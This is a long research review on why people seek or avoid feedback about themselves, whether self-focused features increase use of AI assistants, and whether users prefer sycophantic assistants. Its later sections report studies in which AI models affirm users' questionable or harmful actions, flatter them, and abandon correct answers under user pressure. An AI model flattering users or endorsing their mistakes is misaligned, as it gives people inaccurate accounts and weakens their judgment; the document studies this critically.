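The preprint suggests that its results differ from earlier ones partly because the feedback didn't come from a person. With nobody to impress or disappoint, people may feel freer to look for surprises. This is plausible, but an experiment from the 1980s counts against it.

Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, told women at the University of Texas that a computer was analysing their personalities. The women could then ask it about five areas, including sport, intelligence and social skills, choosing two of six questions in each. Three of the six invited favourable feedback ("What is this person's greatest asset at sports and games?") and three invited unfavourable feedback.

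The main analysis covered the 20 women who saw themselves as clearly strong in one area and clearly weak in another. About their best area, they chose an average of 1.3 favourable questions out of two. About their worst, they chose 1.25 unfavourable ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 48 pairs of college roommates, who expected the answers to come from each other, they got the same pattern. Using a computer evidently doesn't stop people from seeking confirmation. (The unfavourable questions are open to another reading, though, since a woman who asks what is wrong with her tennis may simply want to play better.)

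The women also ranked the five areas by how much they wanted to hear about each. Half of them put their best area first, and only 5 percent put their worst first. If they had to discuss their weaknesses, they wanted bad news, but they would rather have discussed something else. An assistant could satisfy both wishes by talking mostly about what the user already does well, but it would then be flattering the user by saying little about their weaknesses.

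### Choosing feedback that hides the bad news

Economists have looked for the same kind of evasion by paying people to judge themselves accurately. Castagnetti and Schmacker (2022), in *Protecting the ego*, gave participants at Warwick University an IQ test. Some participants then estimated the chance that they had scored in the top half of their session, while the others estimated the chance that a random number assigned to them was in the top half of a group of four. More accurate estimates made them more likely to win £6, so everyone had a reason to choose the most informative feedback.

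Participants could choose between two sources of imperfect hints. One was explicit about both good and bad news, showing good news as a green plus sign with the words "You are in the top half" and bad news in red. The other gave less information overall and showed bad news as a grey sign with three dots. Participants could see how often each sign came up for people in each half, so they could work out that the grey sign was bad news.

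Of the people waiting to hear about their IQ, 36.4 percent chose the source with the grey sign, compared with 17.0 percent of the people with random numbers. To separate the effect of muting bad news from the effect of losing information, another choice offered two equally informative sources, one that greyed out bad news and one that greyed out good news. About 74 percent of the IQ group preferred the source that greyed out bad news, compared with 47 percent of the random-number group, which is close to the 50 percent expected if people were indifferent.

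The grey sign also softened the effect of bad news. In separate sessions, Castagnetti and Schmacker assigned the sources themselves, so that the results wouldn't depend on which sources participants chose. When bad news about IQ came as a grey sign, participants changed their estimates only about half as much as they did after a good sign, allowing for how informative each sign was. There was no clear gap when the bad news was red and explicit, or when the feedback was about a random number. Participants could therefore understand a grey sign well enough when their intelligence wasn't in question.

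For the writer, this source would be a reader who underlines the good sentences and leaves the rest unmarked. The writer could work out what the missing marks mean, but she doesn't have to.

Other people would rather not know how well they did. Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, gave 656 undergraduates an IQ test and then let them bid to learn their results. On average, the students valued learning whether they were in the top or bottom half at 16.5 cents, and learning their exact rank at 40 cents. But about 9 percent would have paid to avoid the information, and students who were less confident in their result were more likely to be in this group.

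Before bidding, each student had received four hints about which half they were in, each with a 75 percent chance of being right. Two hints pointing to the top half and two to the bottom half cancelled out, yet students who got this mix raised their estimate of their chance of being in the top half by an average of 4.8 percentage points. When students did the same task about a robot's performance, they came much closer to treating the hints correctly. The later published version of *Managing Self-Confidence* adds that changes in people's beliefs about their ability affected whether they entered a competition, so an inflated opinion of oneself can affect real decisions.

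Most people in both experiments still wanted the facts. Nearly two thirds of Castagnetti and Schmacker's IQ group chose the more explicit source, and about nine in ten of the students in the other experiment put no negative value on learning their result. The experiments give the third premise some support, but only for a minority of people. They are also better evidence that people want bad news softened than that they want praise, because neither experiment offered a source that praised everyone regardless of their results.

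### Why agreement sounds accurate

People can't check a personality reading against an answer key, so they check it against what they already believe. Markant (2025), in *Self-verification and the perceived reliability of uncertain feedback sources*, shows that this can be a reasonable thing to do. In his model, a source is either reliable, in which case it always tells the truth about a person, or unreliable, in which case it guesses at random. Suppose a woman is 90 percent sure that she is friendly and thinks there is an even chance that the source is reliable. If it calls her friendly, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it is reliable becomes

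(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 64%.

If a woman is sure she is friendly and a source calls her unfriendly, her estimate of the chance that the source is reliable falls to about 17 percent. After four agreements on traits she is equally sure about, it reaches 91 percent, and after four contradictions it is below 1 percent. If she were only 60 percent sure of each trait, four agreements would raise it to no more than 67 percent. A source therefore gains the most credibility by telling people what they are already sure of.

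To test the model, Markant asked people three job-interview-style questions and told them that an AI model would use their answers to predict their traits. In fact, he produced the four predictions by repeating or reversing the participants' own earlier ratings. Among the 156 people he analysed, trust in the supposed AI rose for those who saw matching predictions and fell for those who saw reversed ones. Both changes were larger for traits that matter more to most people's self-image, such as "friendly" and "rude", than for traits such as "poised" and "finicky". People who saw matching predictions were also more interested in getting further predictions.

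As Markant points out, most people believe they are friendly and not rude, so the predictions that matched participants' views of themselves were mostly compliments. His experiment therefore can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of praise. Participants were more interested in further predictions about positive traits than about negative ones, whichever kind of prediction they had seen.

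His results seem to clash with the preprint's. The Israeli students gave up money to go back to questionnaires that had contradicted them, while Markant's participants lost interest in a source that did so. But the students could answer the questions again and perhaps get a better score, whereas Markant's participants could only get more verdicts from an AI they no longer trusted. If people look for contradiction when they can challenge it and avoid it when they can't, the students were probably more interested in correcting their results than in learning about themselves.

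Lavish praise may therefore be a poor way for an assistant to begin with someone who has a low opinion of her own work. The mediocre writer has a reason to doubt an assistant that calls her gifted in its first reply. She may believe it more when it overrates her plot if it has already agreed with her that her dialogue is stiff and her endings are rushed. This follows from Markant's model, but it is a guess, because he didn't test compliments that came after agreement.

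It is easy to get people to agree with a description of themselves without knowing anything about them. The Barnum effect is people's tendency to accept as accurate vague, usually favourable descriptions of themselves that would fit almost anyone. An example is "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself". *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, a review of the research, argues that people accept many such statements because the statements do fit and there is nothing to compare them with, rather than out of gullibility. When the feedback is specific, people can often tell true feedback from false.

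Markant's model helps explain why true but empty statements are so persuasive. If 95 percent of users consider themselves self-critical, an assistant that knows its users well will say so to 95 percent of them, and one that knows nothing can say so to everyone with little risk of being wrong. The statement should therefore barely change a user's trust. But a user who overlooks this and assumes that an ignorant assistant would guess at random will raise her trust from 50 to about 66 percent, and to 93 percent after four such statements.

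A favourable statement that seems true to the user, such as "you hold yourself to high standards", offers both praise and confirmation. Archetypes in year-end recaps are well suited to this. A user who wants to know whether her archetype is specific to her could read a friend's and see whether it fits her just as well.

### An instrument or a social partner

None of these experiments involved a long relationship with an assistant that chats, jokes and remembers. How far their results apply to such an assistant depends on whether users treat it as an impartial measuring tool or as somebody whose opinion of them matters.

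People who see an assistant as something like a bathroom scale, which can show an unwelcome number but can't think less of them, have little reason to fear its criticism. They may behave like the men in Wang and Ma's experiments, who valued a computer program's judgments of their strengths and faults about equally. Flattery would then make the product worse, and these users would want to replace it once they noticed, as they would a scale that took off five kilos.

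She may not notice the flattery, though, if it is vague enough or consists of leaving things out. Treating the source as an instrument also doesn't make people want the whole truth. Castagnetti and Schmacker's participants got their hints from an impersonal source, a computer that drew coloured balls from virtual urns, and many of them still chose to have the bad news muted. If users see assistants as instruments, we should expect assistants to praise them less openly but perhaps to leave out just as much unwelcome information.

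If people see an assistant as a social partner, its criticism can feel like rejection. Kwang and Swann conclude that people stop seeking confirmation of their faults when rejection is a serious risk. They left one study of 50 people out of their final figures because its unfavourable evaluations came with rejection. The usual pattern reversed in that study, with people strongly preferring the favourable evaluator. An audience can have a similar effect. When Mobius and colleagues offered to post students' results on a web page that other participants could see, as well as emailing the results privately, about two thirds of the students put a negative value on the publicity.

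But a social partner doesn't always have to flatter. According to Kwang and Swann, people in secure marriages prefer to be seen as they see themselves. They cite a study in which even people with a high opinion of themselves were less intimate with spouses who rated them extremely favourably. An assistant is in some ways like a long-term spouse, because it will still answer tomorrow however badly the user comes across today. Users who feel secure in this way might come to prefer frank comments. Those who feel judged anyway would have more use for praise, and they probably include a disproportionate number of people with little confidence.

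The same person may well treat the assistant as a calculator when she checks a budget and as a friend when she writes to it after a break-up. An experiment could separate the two attitudes by giving people the same low score from either a bare scoring program or a chatty assistant that knows their name, then measuring what they would give up to get the next score. If they would give up less only when the score comes from the chatty assistant, its memory and friendly manner, which companies add to make it more pleasant to use, would also be increasing the demand for flattery.

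## Whether self-focused features make people use an assistant more

The second premise is that people use an assistant more if it tells them about themselves. This doesn't follow from the first premise, because a person might give up a few cents to see a personality score without opening the app more often.

### What a popular recap can show

Companies keep adding features of this kind. On 1 December 2026 YouTube released its yearly recap, which Google's *Look back at your year with YouTube Recap* (2026) calls "a personalized look at your top creators and viewing habits". GadgetBond's *YouTube Recap 2026 is here with new features* (2026) reports that it included a trivia game, top-fan rankings and a scrapbook of six years of viewing. *YouTube Used AI to Make Your 2026 Recap Extremely Personal* (Torres, 2026) reports that Apple released its own music recap the day before YouTube's, and that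 YouTube used generative AI to turn people's viewing histories into stories.

Assistants offer personal features all year. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes a finance feature that ChatGPT gained in June 2026, which lets users connect their accounts and save "financial memories". Users can also give an assistant a lasting personality that they design. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) lists several tools for this, including ChatGPT's custom instructions, Google's Gems and Meta's AI Studio.

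Companies presumably expect some benefit from these features, but the benefit could be publicity. A recap card that a user posts online is a free advertisement, which may bring in new users without making anyone use the product more.

A count of shares therefore mostly measures how good the advertisement is. A count of sign-ups during a craze for AI caricatures includes everyone who made one picture and left. Surveys don't measure use. *YouTube shares data on how creators are using AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports on a study that YouTube commissioned, in which nearly two-thirds of people who post videos wanted to use AI to insert themselves into the content. Saying so doesn't commit them to using such a feature, and people who post videos are probably keener than most to appear in them.

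Even the share of recap users who come back can mislead. Suppose half of an assistant's users are heavy users and half are light users. Whether or not they open the recap, 90 percent of the heavy users and 40 percent of the light users will return in January. If 60 percent of the heavy users open the recap but only 10 percent of the light users do, then 83 percent of the people who opened it will return, compared with 55 percent of those who didn't. The recap seems to make people more likely to return, although in this example it had no effect on whether anyone did.

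OpenAI could get a better answer from its own records, because users needed a minimum level of activity to get the 2025 recap. Users just above the minimum should closely resemble users just below it, so a sharp difference in their use the following January would suggest that the recap caused it. This comparison would cover only the least active people who qualified.

### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

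In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran a controlled test of chatbot memory. They asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, and randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. One remembered nothing between sessions, one received summaries of earlier conversations, and one received a profile that another AI model had written from the person's answers to a long questionnaire. The analysis covered the 992 people who completed all five sessions and passed at least one attention check.

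Participants rated both personalised chatbots as much more tailored to them, by 0.67 standard deviations for the chatbot with memory and 0.79 for the one with a profile. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.) But they felt no closer to the personalised chatbots. Average closeness was 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with a profile. As people got used to the chatbot, their ratings of closeness and usefulness rose by roughly 0.15 points a session, at similar rates in all three groups.

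About one in ten of the people who finished the first session dropped out before the end, with no clear difference between the groups. This is weak evidence about retention, because Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour and added $4 for finishing. People earned nearly $9 for an average session of 26 minutes, which gave them a good reason to return even if they didn't like the chatbot.

The trial is also a limited test of the second premise. Everyone was talking about their own relationships, so even the chatbot without personalisation was discussing the user. The trial shows that memory adds little to a conversation about oneself, but it doesn't compare such conversations with ones about other topics.

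Memory may have led people to disclose more about themselves. Participants disclosed an average of 3.34 pieces of personal information in messages to the chatbot with memory, compared with 3.04 in messages to the one without. The overall gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but disclosures rose faster over the five days in the memory group. If this effect is real, an assistant that remembers its users will collect more material for recaps and portraits, even if people don't use it more.

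Akbulut and colleagues summarise an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which likewise found that giving a chatbot access to past chats did not make it more appealing. It did make people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. People have more reason to want praise from a friend, so memory could increase the demand for praise without increasing use.

### The same advice with and without the user in it

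If a future trial did find that people returned more often to a personalised assistant, they might be returning because its answers fitted them better. A person with a nut allergy who gets a cake recipe without almonds has a reason to come back, even if the assistant never mentions the allergy. The second premise holds only if people come back because the assistant talks about them.

Rahman and colleagues came closest to separating the two. They recruited 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market and asked them to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. Each person then discussed their ranking with an AI model, which argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. After the discussion, participants ranked the companies again. For a random half of them, the model had to tie every reply to at least one fact about the person's life, such as their job,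 age or income. The researchers assigned each of the six possible rankings equally often in both groups, and kept the evidence and the order of the arguments the same for everyone.

The personal facts had a large effect on decisions. With them, 59 percent of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35 percent without. Participants also felt more influenced, with an average rating of 5.20 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.46 without the facts, a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. But they were no more willing to return, averaging 5.29 with the facts and 5.38 without, a difference of −0.05 standard deviations.

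The averages and their spread give a 95 percent interval for that difference from about half a point lower to a third of a point higher. A large gain is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible, and a company with a billion users might care about it.

Participants also exchanged slightly fewer messages when the model brought up their lives, 11.6 on average instead of 12.6. They may have been less interested, or the model may have persuaded them sooner. Message counts are generally an unreliable measure of interest, because a good answer can end a conversation.

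The experiment deals well with the objection about fit, because participants rated the two sets of replies almost equally for quality (5.86 with the personal facts and 5.92 without). Its weakness is that it used the sort of facts a bank already has. Explaining what a pharmaceutical stock means for someone in the user's income band is a poor substitute for describing the user, as the label "Creative Debugger" does. Participants also stated an intention after a single conversation, and people are often wrong about what they will do later.

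### Talking to a copy of oneself

A chatbot that imitates the user is a more extreme form of self-focus. Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to an AI Mirror*, tested one as support for mild mental health problems. Each of their 180 participants first spent about eight minutes writing messages to comfort a fictional friend who felt like an impostor. For two thirds of them, the researchers used these messages to build a "self-clone", which copied the person's way of writing and claimed to be their future self. Some of the clones also copied how the person gave support. The remaining 60 participants talked to a chatbot that played a counsellor called Sam.

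Shirvani and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement across all participants, though they present the result as a success for the clones. They measured engagement with a questionnaire about thoughts and feelings, on which the clones averaged slightly lower than the counsellor (22.4 points compared with 23.35). People also behaved similarly in all the groups, chatting for about nine minutes and writing about 15 words per message.

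The success appears only among the 64 people who found their clone believable, whose engagement averaged about 25 points. The published averages imply that the other 56 scored about 19, well below the people who had talked to Sam. Shirvani and colleagues compared the believers with everyone in the counsellor group, including people who hadn't taken to Sam. People inclined to enjoy talking to an AI model may also be more likely to find a clone believable, so this comparison can't show that the clone caused their higher engagement.

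The split still suggests that some people respond badly to this kind of self-focus. One participant said of the wise future self, "I find it difficult to believe that I could be that person". Self-verification theory would predict this reaction when someone with a low opinion of themselves receives a flattering portrait. Other participants lost interest when the clone didn't know about their career plans or relationships, which a generic counsellor could ask about but a copy of the user should already know.

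### Whether the novelty lasts

People are usually interested when they first see themselves in a new form. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after that. They used AI to put participants' faces onto the bodies of fitter people doing wall-sits and crunches. Participants watched these videos of an ideal self before doing the exercises, while a control group exercised without watching the videos. The first study lasted one week and included 28 people. The second lasted four weeks and included 31 people, 18 of whom had taken part in the first.

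Interest and enjoyment rose sharply among people who watched the videos, peaked around the fifth to seventh day, and then fell towards the level of the control group. Their performance stayed ahead of the control group's, and in the last week they had improved on their first day by about 31 percentage points more in wall-sits and 28 points more in crunches. Participants described the ideal self as a goal they had gradually made their own.

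The videos seem to have kept helping people after they stopped being exciting, but they didn't visibly keep people in the study. Active participants fell from 31 to 15, and the two groups dropped out at similar rates. With about 15 people in each group, only a very large difference would have shown up, and payment for each completed week gave both groups another reason to stay.

The videos were also repetitive, which one participant blamed for his loss of interest. People who joined for the four-week study had only four of them, two for each exercise. An assistant can write a different remark about its user every day, so its novelty may fade more slowly. *Reimagining Personal Data* (Park, Kim and Lim, 2025) offers some support for this. The researchers gave 16 people a web application that turned personal data into AI-generated images, and interviewed them after a 21-day diary study. Participants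 said that curiosity and imagination motivated them to keep tracking their data. The study had no comparison group, so it's unclear whether they tracked more than they would have with an ordinary chart.

Shirvani and colleagues also looked for a novelty effect by inviting people back to chat with their clones ten weeks later. The 66 who returned gave almost the same engagement scores as before, 21.7 compared with 22.0. They hadn't been unusually enthusiastic the first time, which makes the result more convincing. But no one from the counsellor group came back for comparison. Two chats ten weeks apart also give people little chance to get bored, so the follow-up is better evidence about an annual recap than about an assistant that comments on its user every morning.

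These results suggest that novelty depends on how often the feature appears and how much it changes. A yearly recap may stay fresh for many years because people see it so rarely, but that also means it can't directly account for much of a person's use.

### Attachment, effort and dependence

Experiments that last a few days or weeks could miss an attachment that grows slowly. Skjuve and colleagues asked 169 people in the United States and Britain why they had customised an AI model and what had changed as a result. Some felt closer to it, described it as a friend or partner, or used it more often and for longer. One person said customising it "motivates me more in using it".

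Most of them had practical motives, however. Skjuve and colleagues let people give several reasons, and found that 83 percent wanted more useful or efficient help, 40 percent wanted emotional support or companionship, and only 10 percent wanted the AI model to work as an extension of themselves. Nineteen percent wanted more pushback because they found the standard version too agreeable. When these people talk about a personal AI model, they often mean one that gives better answers and doesn't need as much explained to it.

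The effort people put into building an assistant may also make them use it more. Several participants were proud of what they had built, and one compared watching it to seeing one's children succeed. Some felt responsible for maintaining it or continuing to use it. A person can become attached to an assistant in this way even if it only discusses spreadsheets.

A few participants worried about relying on their AI model too much. One said that customisation sometimes made them think of using it before thinking of doing something themselves, which "might cause a dependency". These accounts show that customisation and heavier use can go together, but not which came first. People who already use an assistant a lot have more reason to spend time customising it. The researchers also recruited only people who had customised an assistant, so the study had no comparison group.

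It therefore remains plausible that a minority of users become attached to an assistant, particularly those who want a companion. Everyone else probably returns mainly for practical help, and a comment about their character is unlikely to change how often they need it.

### Assistants that seem to know too much

Features that talk about the user can also put people off. Torres cites a Wired report that the team behind YouTube's recap wanted it to feel personal without feeling invasive. A viewer may enjoy learning that they watched a lot of cooking videos but be less pleased to learn how many videos about divorce they watched in a particular month.

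Akbulut and colleagues found a seemingly similar reaction. After the first session, people were less inclined to follow advice from the personalised chatbots than from the ordinary one. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations for the chatbot with memory and 0.41 for the one with a profile. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may seem presumptuous if it appears to know people before they have built any rapport with it.

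But the chatbot with memory had no stored information about users on the first day. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that it had only received instructions about how to personalise its answers, and that these may explain the result. The instructions may have made its personal tone seem forced, which can annoy users even when a chatbot knows little about them.

Participants didn't find the personalised chatbots any creepier. This is somewhat surprising for the chatbot with a profile, because the researchers had presented the questionnaire as an eligibility check. The gap in following advice also narrowed over the five days. Mild personal remarks therefore don't seem to drive most people away, at least in a study they have volunteered for. People could respond very differently to a chatbot that brings up something they mentioned during a bad week months ago.

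An average can also hide people who strongly dislike memory. If they turn it off or stop using the assistant, and the company measures engagement only among people who still have it on, memory will look better than it is.

### How to isolate self-focus

None of these studies measured how often unpaid participants came back to a general-purpose assistant because it talked about them. An experiment that measured this would need to give everyone equally useful answers.

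The experiment could run inside a working assistant, with users who have memory switched on. The assistant would use the same stored facts to shape every answer, and the company would randomly vary only the text added to the answer. If a user with a nut allergy asked for a cake recipe, one version of the assistant would leave out the almonds without mentioning it. A second would give the same recipe and add a sentence about the user, for example that she usually bakes on Sundays and likes recipes with few steps. A third would give the same recipe and add an equally long and friendly sentence about the history of the cake.

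Comparing the sentence about the user with the sentence about the cake would show the effect of self-focus. Comparing the sentence about the cake with the plain recipe would show whether people just like a chattier assistant. The remarks about the user would have to be accurate and neutral, because people might come back for compliments, and memory may also make a model more agreeable. Independent judges could check that the recipes were equally good and that none of the responses contained flattery.

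The main outcome would be the share of people still using the assistant after several months, counting everyone who started, including those who turned memory off. The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in retention from 50 to 51 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.01² ≈ 39,000 people.

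With 330 people per version, about the size of each group in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the experiment would reliably detect only a rise of about 11 percentage points or more. University researchers can seldom recruit 39,000 people per version, but a large AI company could do so in an afternoon.

Recaps need a simpler experiment. The company could withhold the recap from a random tenth of the people who qualify for it and compare their use of the assistant with the rest's until the spring.

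## Whether users prefer assistants that flatter them

Researchers have tested whether users prefer flattering assistants by having people use AI models that agree with them to different degrees. People usually prefer an assistant that takes their side to one that tells them they are wrong, but they don't seem to like an ordinary chatbot any better when it becomes even more agreeable. Most of these experiments tested agreement with a person's opinions or actions rather than praise of the person, so they test the third premise only indirectly.

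### Asking who was in the wrong

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 AI models side with the user, then tested how people respond when a model sides with them.

They gave the models three collections of text. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a piece of work.

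For each model, they calculated

endorsement rate = answers that explicitly affirm the action / (answers that explicitly affirm it + answers that explicitly don't).

On the advice requests, humans affirmed the action 39 percent of the time, and the paper reports that the models' rate was 48 percent higher on average. The models also sided with 51 percent of the Reddit posters and affirmed 47 percent of the harmful actions. Overall, the paper reports that AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, compared with 50 percent in the 2025 preprint. These gaps are probably in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design, and no percentage increase on zero gives 51. If so, the models affirmed about 87 percent of the actions in the advice requests.

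The rate counts only answers that took an explicit side. For a typical model, that was 885 answers to the 3,027 advice requests. According to the preprint, models still affirmed actions much more often than humans did when the researchers included the other answers.

The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone asked whether it was okay to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human answer explained that the park had no bins because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o took the person's side and called their intention to clean up "commendable". That reply both agrees with the person and compliments them, but the endorsement rate records only the agreement.

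Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, whose plans they had recorded in advance. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either took their side or told them, as the forum had, that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified.

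The table shows how much the agreeing replies changed people's answers, in points on scales of about seven points.

| | Imagined quarrel, varying the tone | Imagined quarrel, varying the supposed author | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
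| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair covered apologising, doing something to improve matters and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. In these letters, 75 percent of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received an agreeing one.

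People didn't seem to notice that the model was taking their side. They often described the agreeing model as "objective" or "honest", and according to the preprint, they described the disapproving model this way about as often. Users who mistake agreement for an independent verdict have no reason to mark the model down for it. Telling people that a reply came from an AI model rather than a human lowered their trust in it, but agreement influenced them just as much.

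In the live chats, intention to return rose by about 13 percent, which implies an increase from roughly 4.7 to 5.3 points. The paper says that sycophancy "drives engagement", but the researchers didn't track whether anyone came back. Participants only rated how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions, at the end of a session they were paid to complete. A person could sincerely intend to return and then have no similar question for months. The experiments show that agreement makes people think better of an assistant, but not that it increases retention.

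### How much agreement is enough

In the live chats, the alternative to the agreeable model was one instructed to disapprove, so people may simply have disliked being condemned. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as quiet approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a study in which 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The researchers created the neutral model by having a second AI call remove validating language from each reply. When asked which model they would most want to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. About a third would have done so if people had no preference.

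The people who chose the most agreeable model tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging model more often said it gave the most objective advice. The result supports the third premise better than a comparison with a disapproving model does, although 45 percent of people preferred one of the less agreeable models. Removing every validating phrase may also have made the neutral replies sound colder than a normal assistant's.

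To learn whether a company would gain from making its assistant more sycophantic, researchers need to compare the sycophantic version with an ordinary chatbot. Naveed and Fain (2026) made this comparison in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, using four versions of the same model. They gave the ordinary version no special instructions and told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. They told the fourth, "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason.

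In Naveed and Fain's first study, 200 people each used one of these versions to discuss stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. People rated the objective version as less respectful than the strongly sycophantic one (3.66 out of 5 compared with 4.47). They were also less satisfied with it than with the ordinary version (3.76 compared with 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 compared with 4.26). But these ratings did not differ significantly between the ordinary version and either sycophantic one.

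The objective version made people less sure of themselves in 13.9 percent of discussions, compared with 3.6 percent for the ordinary version. People still exchanged about as many messages with the objective version as with the others, so lower satisfaction didn't reduce use within the session. However, participants were paid and had three topics to discuss, so they couldn't easily stop early.

The "accuracy" in the title was measured in a separate test without human participants, in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent. The people who rated the assistants didn't see these answers, and the policy questions they discussed had no agreed right answer. The study therefore doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong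 answers, as Naveed and Fain point out. They also can't tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement itself or its tone.

In the second study, 198 people wrote two complaint emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. People who received objective feedback added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who received mildly sycophantic feedback. But the final emails did not clearly differ in quality when an AI graded them. Writers have little reason to object to sycophantic feedback if it doesn't visibly make a short email worse.

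*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* presents the best evidence that people dislike extra sycophancy. In this experiment, 1,510 people each made ten of thirty decisions, such as how much money to invest or how much to share with a stranger. Before six or seven of these decisions, they discussed their options with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one the researchers had told to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. That instruction raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the person's leaning from 62 to 77 percent, and made it more flattering in all thirty decisions.

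After each decision, participants chose whether a later conversation should use the same chatbot or a different one. The researchers carried out one such choice for a random 1 percent of participants, to give people a reason to choose carefully. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, from an average of about 65 percent, though chance could easily explain a difference that small. The choice of model made a larger difference, as people were 5.6 percentage points more likely to choose the same chatbot again when it used the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o.

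These results are compatible if people's approval rises as an assistant goes from disapproving to ordinarily friendly, then levels off. Ordinary chatbots are already quite agreeable. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the version without special instructions matched the user's stated view 72 to 80 percent of the time. User preferences may therefore help explain why assistants agree with people so much, while giving companies little reason to make them agree more.

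But this explanation combines experiments on different topics. A person who wants no extra reassurance about an investment may want plenty of it after a break-up. To test whether approval levels off, researchers would need to compare several levels of agreement within each topic.

### Shared opinions and shared personality

An assistant that remembers its users could also adapt to resemble them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) tested two ways of doing this with 1,000 people in Britain. Each person spent three to five minutes talking with an AI model about a proposal, such as taxing the rich more or using animals in research. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

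People rated the model as more competent, trustworthy, warm and satisfying when it shared their opinion. The effects were modest. Agreement with the model correlated with satisfaction at 0.22 when the model argued in favour and 0.14 when it argued against. Matching the model's personality to the user's didn't help. Introverts and extroverts liked the extroverted model about equally, but introverts were less satisfied than extroverts with the introverted one. Eder and colleagues suggest that two reserved partners may find it hard to keep a conversation going.

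These results suggest that people value agreement more than resemblance. They provide little evidence about praise, because a model that agrees with someone about animal research hasn't praised them. The preference may come as much from wanting confirmation as from wanting praise.

Participants also rated the model as more persuasive when it already agreed with them, even though they changed their opinions more after talking to a model that disagreed. A person may therefore give a low rating to a conversation that made them reconsider their opinion.

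### Feeling surer without learning more

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a task in which agreement can stop people from finding the right answer. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural guess is narrower, such as that the numbers go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them another sequence.

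When the chatbot gave random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule. Only 8.4 percent found it when the chatbot chose sequences that fitted their guess, and 5.9 percent found it with an ordinary chatbot. Participants' confidence fell by 57 points out of 100 with random sequences, but rose by 9.5 points with confirming sequences and by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot.

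People can become overconfident in this way even if they reason well. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" or "any three even numbers". To keep the sums simple, suppose that 20 sequences fit the narrow rule and 200 fit the broad one. She guesses the narrow rule, and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12. If she assumes that it picked at random from the sequences the true rule allows, the chance that her guess is right becomes

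(0.5 × 1/20) / (0.5 × 1/20 + 0.5 × 1/200) ≈ 91%.

A second example of this kind raises it to 99 percent. But the chatbot picked both examples because they fitted her guess, so they were no evidence for it. A random sequence would probably have broken the pattern. For example, 2-8-14 would have shown her immediately that the narrow rule was wrong.

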